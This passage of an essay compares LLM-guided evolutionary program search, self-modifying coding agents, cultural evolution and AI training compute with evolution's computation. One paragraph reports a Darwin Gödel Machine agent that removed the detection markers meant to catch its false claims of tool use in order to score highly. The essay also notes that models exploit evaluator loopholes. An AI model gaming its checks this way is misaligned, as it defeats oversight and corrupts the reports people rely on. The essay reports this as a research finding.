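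Later systems suggest that the method can be simple and inexpensive. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new circle-packing records, found at a total cost of $28. Its system is a single script that prompts a model for one new program at a time and keeps no evolutionary database. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses a similar method to bound how many ones a matrix can contain without forming a forbidden pattern. But *TurboEvolve* (2026) still lists the number of samples and large differences between repeated runs as practical limits.

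### An agent that edits its own code

Researchers can apply the same method to the system that proposes the changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses tests instead.

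Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that lets it use tools, such as a file editor. Only the code changes. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of every later agent that can still edit code. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent analyses the records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent, first on 10 programming tasks and then on more if it does well.

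After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best.

Some of the measured gain came from luck in the tests. On the 50 tasks used in the Polyglot search, the score rose from 14.0% for the first agent to 38.0% for the best one, a gain of 24 percentage points, but on the full set the gain was only 16.5 points. Selecting on noisy scores favours lucky candidates, as it did in the 2018 search for image classifiers, so the SWE-bench result may also be too high. Some of the improvement was still real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench search also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which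 that search had not used.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to the agents could not help with later modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a bad change made further progress harder. Both controls did worse than the full system. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in performance, much as some populations in Avida reached EQU through harmful mutations. Neither control used random edits, so this experiment doesn't show how many trials the language model saved either.

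A SWE-bench run produced only 80 new agents, but it took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees. Testing was expensive because each agent had to attempt many programming tasks.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents for not falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent cheated by removing the markers that the researchers' program used to detect such claims, and it got a high score. The researchers could see this because they kept a record of every change.

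### Whether the improvements speed up research

Self-improvement becomes rapid only if improvements make later ones come sooner. In the first control, a fixed agent modified the others, and they made less progress than agents that modified themselves, which is some evidence for this effect. But Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would keep improving in a longer run. The language model and the rules for choosing parents never changed. The researchers left training a new model for future work because it takes so much computation.

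Later designs let agents change more of the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes "Hyperagents", which can rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates agents by the productivity of all their descendants. This could help a search keep an agent that scores badly but is a good starting point for others.

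AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini shows why such a feedback loop can be weak. Making one operation 23% faster reduced the total training time by only 1%, so that operation can have taken only about 5% of the time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive savings of 1%. Faster training also doesn't necessarily make the resulting model better at finding the next improvement.

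Google has since reported wider use. In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company says it regularly uses the system to design its next AI chips. It also says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's cache, its fast temporary memory, a task that had previously taken people months of concentrated work. These are Google's own figures for a product it sells. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview for Google Cloud customers and later added that the system had become generally available in July 2026.

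Greatly speeding up one task may have little effect on research as a whole if people still do the other tasks at the old speed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. If setting up a problem takes six months and the search takes two days, a faster search hardly changes the total time.

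For now, the broader evidence also supports useful automation of parts of AI research more than it supports rapid self-improvement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found no sustained twofold speed-up from AI in its research. Cunningham and colleagues argued in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to produce rapid acceleration. Both judgements are about current systems, and the changes that language models propose should improve as the models do.

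### Searches that lack a good test

A language model can guide an evolutionary search without a theory of intelligence, which undermines the claim that we must choose between blind search and understanding. ShinkaEvolve, for example, needed only 150 trials to improve a result that experts had already worked on.

A sceptic could object that the search still depends on human understanding, because the models learned from human code. This is partly true, as Roitblat argued about generative AI in general, but the systems have combined known techniques into results that nobody had found before. The objection is stronger for problems that require ideas unlike anything in the training data, because the patterns a model has learned could then lead the search in the wrong direction.

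A more serious difficulty is that the search needs a fast and reliable test. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a computer can score candidates quickly and the score shows how much better one is than another. In 2023 they considered proving theorems outside its scope because they saw no clear way to score partial progress. Gideoni and colleagues cite more recent work in which AlphaEvolve and a much simpler system both found proofs for open problems, so this limit has been overcome in at least some cases. Novikov and colleagues still consider tasks that require experiments by hand out of scope.

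General intelligence may be much harder to test. Suppose a search needed only 1,000 candidates, but each test took as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, about 10^24 FLOP. The total would be 10^27 FLOP, fourteen orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor. But there is no reason to expect 1,000 candidates to be enough, since that figure comes from problems with precise scores. Shorter tests would have the same weakness as scoring optimisers on small models.

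The test used to score programs must also be hard to exploit. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) says that people must design an "unhackable" evaluator by hand, because language models can exploit loopholes. Blind search finds loopholes too, as when AutoML-Zero's programs relied on a calculation that happened to work on small pictures. A language model may find them in fewer trials, because the knowledge that helps it write good programs can also help it defeat a badly designed test.

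The sceptic's reply therefore seems strong when the goal is general intelligence itself. It is weaker for many engineering tasks within AI research, where a computer can measure training time, memory use or accuracy. Language models could keep improving results on those tasks even if nobody finds a good test of general intelligence, although people would still have to decide whether the resulting systems were more intelligent.

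## Cultural evolution as a faster search

Cumulative cultural evolution is a partly guided search in which people build up skills and tools by copying, modifying and selectively keeping them. A bow-maker tries a slightly longer bow, keeps the change if his arrows fly faster, and teaches the design to his nephew, who makes changes of his own. After enough generations, the community may have a bow that none of its members could have invented alone. This process falls somewhere between natural selection and deliberate design, and researchers disagree about how much it depends on understanding.

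### How techniques improve

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the theory by adapting mathematical models from population genetics. New versions of a technique arise through copying errors and experiments. People then copy selectively, for instance by imitating the best hunter in the camp, so useful versions tend to spread. Imitation and teaching preserve them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the result to a ratchet, because accurate copying stops a technique from slipping back between improvements.

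Laboratory experiments support parts of this account. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, an overview of such work, reports that improvements accumulate more readily when people can teach or talk to one another, and when groups are larger. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment in which participants learned tasks such as tying complex knots. Groups made much more progress when each newcomer could watch five predecessors than when each could watch only one.

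*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) gives two reasons to expect culture to change faster than genes. People can change a technique on purpose and pass on the improved version, whereas mutations arise blindly. A technique can also spread between friends and strangers, as well as from parents to children. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation takes 875 generations to spread, or 17,500 years at twenty years per generation, whereas a technique can spread within one lifetime.

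The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses bitter manioc, a starchy root that releases cyanide, to argue that people can preserve a good technique without understanding it. In the Colombian Amazon, people scrape and grate the root, then wash it to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the rest for two days before baking it. Boiling the root alone removes most of the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but enough cyanide can remain to cause harm over the years.

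A cook who skipped the two-day wait would save time and notice nothing wrong, because the harm appears too late for her to connect it with the change. She would conclude that the shorter recipe is better. Cooks who faithfully copy the longer recipe avoid this mistake, and their families may stay healthier and attract more imitators. Faithful copying can also preserve useless steps.

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can transmit a technique without knowing why it works, but points out that they may be unable to adapt it when circumstances change. Someone who has to prepare a different root, or has lost access to the usual materials, needs some idea of what each step does. This seems right, and it suggests that people need understanding more to adapt a technique than to preserve it.

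### How fast artefacts change

Perreault tested whether culture really is faster by comparing 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates in animals. The artefacts included spear and arrow points, pots, clay pipes, houses and window glass. He used only simple measurements, such as length or thickness, and expressed each rate in darwins:

rate = |ln(x₂/x₁)| / t,

where x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is therefore a change by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a million years.

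The raw averages were fairly close, at 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. But both kinds of rate depend on the length of time over which change is measured. If a pot rim gets 2% thicker one year and 2% thinner the next, it changes quickly when measured each year but hardly at all over two years. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared them over equal periods.

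| Period | Typical change in an animal's body | Typical change in an artefact | Artefact rate relative to animal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month or so | 1% | 1% | About equal |
| One year | 1.5% | 2.2% | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% | 5.7 times |

The speed advantage of artefacts over animals grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each tenfold increase in the period. If the lines were extended to a million years, artefacts would change only about 22 times as fast as animals, much less than one might guess from the last few centuries of technology.

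The comparison understates culture's advantage, because many of the fastest-changing animals have short lives. When Perreault measured change per generation, assuming twenty-year human generations and leaving out fossils, culture changed faster over every period. He also thinks archaeologists miss some of the fastest cultural changes, because when tools change abruptly, they often can't tell whether the inhabitants invented something or newcomers replaced them. He therefore used only sites that seemed to have continuous populations.

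A bigger problem for anyone interested in search is that a change in size isn't necessarily an improvement. A pot can get thicker because of fashion, while the replacement of bows by guns would not show up in measurements of bow length. Perreault's figures therefore support the claim that culture changes faster, but they don't measure how much faster it finds better designs.

Cultural evolution has not always been fast, either. *Culture without copying or selection* gives the example of the Acheulean hand-axe, a stone tool whose standard form stayed the same for hundreds of thousands of years. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes long periods of little change in the archaeological record, broken by short bursts, and notes that populations have sometimes lost many of their skills. The ability to copy and improve tools evidently did not guarantee quick progress.

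### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Boyd and two colleagues published an experiment on whether people can improve a technology without learning anything about how it works. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, participants tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes.

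Two things determined the wheel's speed. It spun up more easily with the weights close to the hub, and it got a better start if it was unbalanced in the right direction. These effects conflict, because a weight close to the hub does little to unbalance the wheel.

French university students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts and saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students' pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so they had a reason to pass on good arrangements. The average speed on a student's final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so the chains closed nearly three-quarters of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum.

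After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5. Guessing would have given 3.3, because "no difference" was a third possible answer. The students therefore knew something about the wheel, but later generations knew no more than the first.

In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to speed or understanding. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both effects, and the rest got one that covered a single effect or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better and the other worse, apparently because they tried fewer kinds of wheel. A partial theory can guide a search toward some improvements and away from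 others.

The experiment is good evidence that performance can rise without a matching rise in understanding. It doesn't show how much passing wheels between people contributed, because nobody worked alone for 25 attempts, and a single student with that many tries might have done as well. Boyd cites an earlier experiment that did compare people with and without social information, on a computer task of building tools to make other tools. He says the advantage of learning from others grew as the task became more complicated.

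The students' search wasn't blind either. With 12 positions on each spoke, there were 20,736 possible wheels, and a chain tried at most 25 of them. The students mostly avoided arrangements that made the wheel worse in both respects. The anthropologist Olivier Morin told Scientific American that imperfect understanding is not the same as none, and that "learners do not tinker at random".

### The case for technical reasoning

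Osiurak and Reynaud argue that most accounts of cumulative culture focus on social skills, such as imitation and teaching, and neglect people's ability to reason about physical objects. They call this ability technical reasoning. It doesn't require words or an explicit theory. Someone who has used a sharp stone to cut meat may see that a sharp shell would also work, without being able to explain why.

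Osiurak and his colleagues suspected that the test in the wheel experiment had hidden some of what the students learned. One of the researchers explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that the "no difference" option was always wrong, so a student who assumed that all three answers were equally common would choose it about a third of the time and lose those points. The team built a copy of the wheel in Lyon, wrote new tests without that option and ran the experiment again. This time, understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

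*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (2022) found the same pattern in a second experiment, where participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier solutions. The solutions still improved over the generations, and they also grew more alike. If people had simply been copying, the lost information should have made improvements harder to keep, so the continued improvement suggests that people filled the gaps by reasoning about the system.

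The Lyon results show that understanding can increase as a tool improves, but not that the understanding caused the improvement. People who inherit a fast wheel may learn from it why it is fast, in which case the search would be producing the understanding.

In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues describe a third version of the experiment, which they ran in Gothenburg with 90 participants in 18 chains. They scored each written theory from 0 to 4, and the scores rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. Participants with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the wheel-comparison test were unrelated to either theory scores or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants had to compare wheels when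 they had practised building them.

The "no difference" option can't fully explain the original result, since the Gothenburg test also left it out and still showed no link between scores and speed. The written theories seem a better measure of what people had learned, but each participant after the first had read the previous person's theory, so a good theory could spread by copying, just as a good wheel could.

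In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd agree that technical reasoning contributes to cumulative culture, but object that Osiurak and Reynaud neglect the time and energy it would take to acquire skills without learning from others. Their objection is about how much computation a search needs. A person who could in principle work out how to make a poisoned arrow might starve or poison himself before he succeeded, and copying others lets him avoid those failures.

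*The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, reports that brain areas associated with technical reasoning are active while people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. This suggests that people reason about what they see when they learn from others, but the activity does not show that their reasoning was correct or that it improved any tool.

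In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes thinks the dispute is partly about definitions. She says supporters of technical reasoning have not shown whether it is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning applied to physical objects. But she credits them with trying to explain what happens in a learner's mind, while their opponents treat copying as a process that turns one person's behaviour into another's. She also warns against treating people in modern Western societies as typical of our Stone Age ancestors.

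ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports field interviews with 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. The researchers asked how changes to a bow, such as a stronger pull or a greater distance between the string and the bow, would affect the arrow's speed. The bow-makers understood some effects but not others, and some of their choices followed custom instead of performance. Older men did no better than younger ones. The Hadza get most of their meat with their bows, so partial knowledge was clearly enough to make a good weapon.

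The interviews record what people know about a bow that already exists. They don't show what the people who first improved it understood, and those people may have known more about the part they were changing. Jacob Harris, who led the study, says the two explanations are not mutually exclusive. The experiments also suggest this, and it seems reasonable to treat culture as a partly guided search, with more guidance for some problems than for others.

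### Culture's computation

Multiplying the earlier figures of 10^11 people and 10^24 FLOP per brain (thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s) gives a rough upper limit of 10^35 FLOP for the neural computation behind all of human culture, six orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor.

Most of those 10^35 FLOP had little to do with improving techniques, since brains also keep people upright, recognise faces and dream. Nobody has measured what fraction went into learning, testing or improving something that other people later used, but if it were, for illustration, one operation in a thousand, the total would be 10^32 FLOP. The 10^35 limit also depends on the figure for a brain. It would be 10^41 FLOP at 10^21 FLOP/s, the rate that Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough. But someone who counts a million times more computation in human neurons should probably raise the figure for worms too, which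 would restore much of the gap.

The difference in computation doesn't show that culture is a million times more efficient than natural selection, partly because culture ran on brains that natural selection had already produced. A newborn child comes with the ability to see, remember, imitate and learn a language, and the 10^35 FLOP for culture includes none of the computation that went into evolving those abilities. Anyone starting without such brains would have to run both searches, and culture's 10^35 FLOP would add only one part in a million to natural selection's 10^41.

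Natural selection produced animals that can learn, while culture produced bows, recipes and eventually computers. There is no common scale for comparing a better bow with a better brain, so dividing one search's total computation by the other's does not give their relative efficiency.

Much of the gap also comes from the worms in Cotra's total. By the earlier estimate, the hominin branch performed only about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, a fifth of the limit for culture. These two totals partly overlap. When an early human made a stone tool and used it to butcher an animal, the result affected both whether the technique spread and whether the toolmaker's genes did. The same lifetime of brain activity was a trial in both searches, so adding the totals would count it twice.

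Finally, both figures leave out the physical world, which tests a rolling wheel or an arrow in flight without any neural computation.

### How much the guidance was worth

Cultural evolution gives optimists a second, very different example of search working without a full theory. People made effective bows for thousands of years before physicists could explain them, which is a reason to doubt Allen and Greaves's assumption that a complex design requires a theory first. Culture also shows that a population's abilities can improve enormously without much change in its brains. An AI system might likewise become more capable by accumulating methods, even if nobody improved the underlying network.

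A sceptic can reply that every step in this history depended on minds that partly understood what they were doing. The students in Lille tried sensible wheel configurations, and the Hadza knew that some changes would make an arrow faster, so culture cannot show that blind search is feasible with a realistic amount of computation. Cultural evolution can also be slow. Hand-axes hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, although their makers had large brains and could copy one another. And a maker can test a bow within seconds, while the effect of a change to an intelligent system may be as hard to judge as the effect of skipping a step in preparing manioc.

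The sceptic's reply is correct about blind search, but it also weakens the claim that rapid improvement has to wait for a scientific theory of intelligence, because partial and sometimes mistaken ideas were enough to keep technology improving. We don't know how many trials those ideas saved. Researchers could find out for the wheel by having a computer change the weights at random and pass on its results under the same rules as the students. Neither the original experiment nor the Gothenburg one included such a control.

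Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that we can learn little about AI from evolution's total computation can make the same objection to the 10^35 FLOP. That is the amount of computation people's brains did while culture developed, and engineers do not have to repeat that history because they inherit its results, including the written text on which developers train language models.

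## The gap between evolution's computation and AI training compute

The largest AI training run with a published estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so Cotra's total for evolution is about 200 trillion times larger. The engineers who trained the model started with human text and human designs, and it isn't obvious that evolution is the right comparison for a training run. The gap of 14 orders of magnitude therefore isn't a reliable measure of how much computation evolution wasted.

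### The largest training runs

Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, according to Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are near 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Newer models have probably used more compute, but their developers rarely publish enough detail for a direct estimate. A contributor to the forum discussion *My picture of the present in AI* suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate assumes 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 low-precision FLOP/s, running for three months at 40% of full speed, which comes to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

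OpenAI has not published a training compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. But PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the run used more than 100,000 chips. If each chip averaged 1 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for three months, the total would be about 10^27 FLOP again. The speed and the length of the run are guesses.

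Some recent runs were smaller. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft trained its MAI-Base-2 model on 16,000 newer Nvidia chips for 38 days. At the same speed per chip, that is 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

| Computation | FLOP | How many times larger Cotra's anchor is |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10^23 | 10^18 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^15 |
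| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Mythos (forum estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^13 |
| All the world's AI chips for a year | 10^30 | 10^11 |

The last row uses a January 2026 count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even at full speed, those chips together would need about 100 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

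These figures cover only the final training run. Evolution's total includes every animal whose lineage died out, so a fair comparison should also include the experiments that AI developers tried and abandoned. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rises from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and that much of this went to experiments.

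The number of chips a company has limits how much this could matter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Over a year, that is at most about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, including the computation for answering users' questions. Even if all of it were counted toward a single model, the gap would still be almost 12 orders of magnitude.

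### How long growth would take to close the gap

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020. Alexander uses a different measure, "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms. If a new method needs a third of the computation to train an equally good model, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute. He reports that effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, with a factor of 3.6 from more computation and a factor of 3.0 from better algorithms.

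The table shows how long training compute would take to grow from Grok 4's level to 10^41 FLOP under each kind of growth and under two slower trends from the same Epoch AI page.

| What sets the pace | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 10.7 times | 14 | 2039 |
| Training compute | 5 times | 20 | 2046 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 36 | 2061 |
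| Chip performance per dollar, with constant spending | 1.49 times | 83 | 2108 |

The 2046 date is not a realistic forecast. Training compute has grown faster than chip sales because developers have devoted more chips to each run and trained for longer. Grok 4 used about a two-thousandth of the computation the world's AI chips could do in a year. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and total capacity only 2.5-fold, in about 11 years a single run will need a full year of the world's capacity. That run would use about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, less than a millionth of the estimate for evolution.

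Money would run out too. The cost of the largest runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a cost of $100 million would grow to nearly $10^19 after 20 years, many thousands of times the world's annual economic output.

Energy is a harder limit. By the forum contributor's figures, 200,000 H100s and their supporting equipment draw about 300 megawatts, which works out at 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in 19,000 years. Chips that reached Landauer's minimum would need roughly 1–8% of one year's sunlight, if each FLOP takes the 100 to 1,000 bit erasures that Erdil assumed. Physics doesn't quite rule out a run of this size on Earth, but chips would first have to become vastly more efficient.

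Growth could slow long before any of these limits. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs and warns that it could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Second Thoughts points out in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that the boom began with chip factories and enormous amounts of digital text already in place, and expects some of these advantages to run out. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which would mean compute growing about fourfold a year from 2026.

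The 2039 date has a different problem because it uses effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations performed for improvements in algorithms. Reaching 10^41 effective FLOP would mean that a training run performed as well as one that used 10^41 actual FLOP with older algorithms. Nobody can check that equivalence, since the older algorithms might stop benefiting from more compute long before 10^41 FLOP. Better ways of training neural networks also don't speed up a rerun of natural selection.

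### What models can do with this much computation

The best models can now do some things that very few people can. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes giving the company's models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. They began producing what he calls groundbreaking results after OpenAI upgraded the underlying model. In *AI #196*, published the same month, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He said the proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

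OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments. OpenAI also credits Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

People disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" when Astra came out. Brockman, who like Huang has a commercial interest in the answer, called the term blurry and said the threshold most people have in mind might fall at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

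Models' abilities are also uneven. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), Astra led on mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Mowshowitz found in *AI #197* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

A model's abilities also don't follow directly from the size of its main training run, called pretraining, so a single figure in FLOP doesn't capture improvements made in other ways. Pachocki measures pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that by this measure OpenAI's models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length before answering.

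### What models inherit

A language model learns mostly from things people wrote. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated data, including web pages and public code. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of the work they do.

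If people spent an average of one second writing each of Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens, then at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the writing alone took 3 × 10^28 FLOP, about 60 times as much as training Grok 4. This estimate is crude, because web pages contain a lot of copied text, while a sentence in a scientific paper may report months of work. It also leaves out the computation the writers used to learn what they needed to know before they could write.

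A model trained on human writing can skip most of the search that produced the knowledge in it. For example, it can learn from a few sentences how to make bitter manioc safe to eat. It can also learn ways of reasoning from worked proofs and corrected programs instead of finding them by trial and error.

One could count all of this as part of the model's training compute. The total would then include the 10^35 FLOP or less that human brains have performed during the history of culture, and the 10^41 FLOP performed by the nervous systems that came before and alongside them. The gap would disappear, because the model's total would include everything evolution did. If we count only the computation done on chips, the gap is 14 orders of magnitude. Neither method measures how wasteful evolution was, because the first makes the two totals equal by definition, and the second compares the computation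 used to invent something with the computation used to learn from people who already have it.

AI models now also inherit from earlier models. OpenAI generated some of Astra's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so part of the computation used to train those models contributed to Astra.

A training run also inherits the model's design from earlier research. Gradient training, the Transformer and many later refinements took decades of work, including human thought and failed experiments on computers. Such components accounted for much of the success of the architecture searches described earlier. To measure more cleanly how much compute guidance saves, researchers could compare blind search with gradient training on the same task, with no human examples for either. They have done this only for small tasks.

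What we count as evolution's computation matters just as much. Leaving out nematodes and counting only hominins gives 2 × 10^34 FLOP, which is 40 million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

Evolution may be the wrong comparison for AI training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that training a model is more like the learning a person does within one lifetime. On his view, the genome corresponds to the code that specifies how the system learns, and evolution corresponds to the work of the researchers who write that code.

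Cotra calls this comparison the "lifetime anchor". It counts the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 10^24 FLOP, so training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation. Epoch AI's summary of her report gives about 10^27 FLOP for the same period, which would require a brain to perform 10^18 FLOP/s. Training Grok 4 would then have taken half as much computation as the brain performs by 32, so the gap of 14 orders of magnitude disappears under either estimate.

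Cotra thought the lifetime figure was too low for transformative AI. Human inventions are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and the figure implied that models that existed by 2020 had a substantial chance of being transformative, which they weren't. She raised her central estimate for this anchor to 10^28 and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

The sizes of what evolution and training produce support Byrnes. The human genome, at 750 million bytes, is about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. MAI-Base-2's 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 5.6 trillion bytes, about 7,500 times the size of the genome. Training therefore produces something more like a finished brain, full of particular knowledge, than the compact instructions evolution produces.

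But evolution has already shaped a newborn animal's brain. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador used the same mismatch to argue for a "genomic bottleneck", meaning that evolution could pass on only compact rules for growing the brain's wiring. He argued that these rules give animals much of their behaviour at birth or soon after, and that animals learn the rest quickly because their wiring already suits the task. Most neural networks start with random weights, so on his account training one has to do some of the work that evolution did for animals.

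MAI-Thinking-1 trained on far more text than a person could read. Cotra assumed that people read three or four words a second. At four words a second, someone reading nonstop for thirty years would get through about 4 billion words. The model's training data is thousands of times larger. Children learn from far less language, perhaps because evolution gave them a good starting point, though they also learn from sight, touch and their own actions.

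Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took a similar position in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he called pretraining a kind of "crappy evolution". He meant that it is the practical way to give a system a starting point from which it can learn by acting. He said that pretraining both fills the model with knowledge and develops general abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He suspected that models might do better with less of the knowledge.

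Pretraining seems best described as doing part of evolution's work and part of a lifetime's learning, while researchers do the rest of evolution's work when they design the system. But pretraining gets its starting point by imitating people whom evolution had already produced, so the small amount of computation it uses is weak evidence about how much a search would need if there were nobody to imitate.

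### Why Cotra's forecast was too late

The median date for transformative AI in Cotra's report was around 2050. In a February 2026 retrospective, Alexander asks why that date now looks about twenty years too late when the report got so much right about the growth of AI. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the forecast's assumptions with what happened between 2020 and 2025.

Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200% a year. After five years, 30% annual improvement makes the same computation 3.7 times as effective, while 200% makes it 243 times as effective.

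Cotra's main source was a study of image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an improvement of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark but not on transformative AI. Alexander thinks she should have assumed faster progress. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found the simplest savings.

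Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 that Cotra's assumptions implied. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale, which supports Alexander's diagnosis. Most of the rest came from smaller underestimates, including her omission of longer training runs. When Crox put the observed growth into researcher Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the projected date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

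Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with noticing how much could depend on it. The model also used single values for such inputs instead of ranges, which would have shown how sensitive the date was to them.

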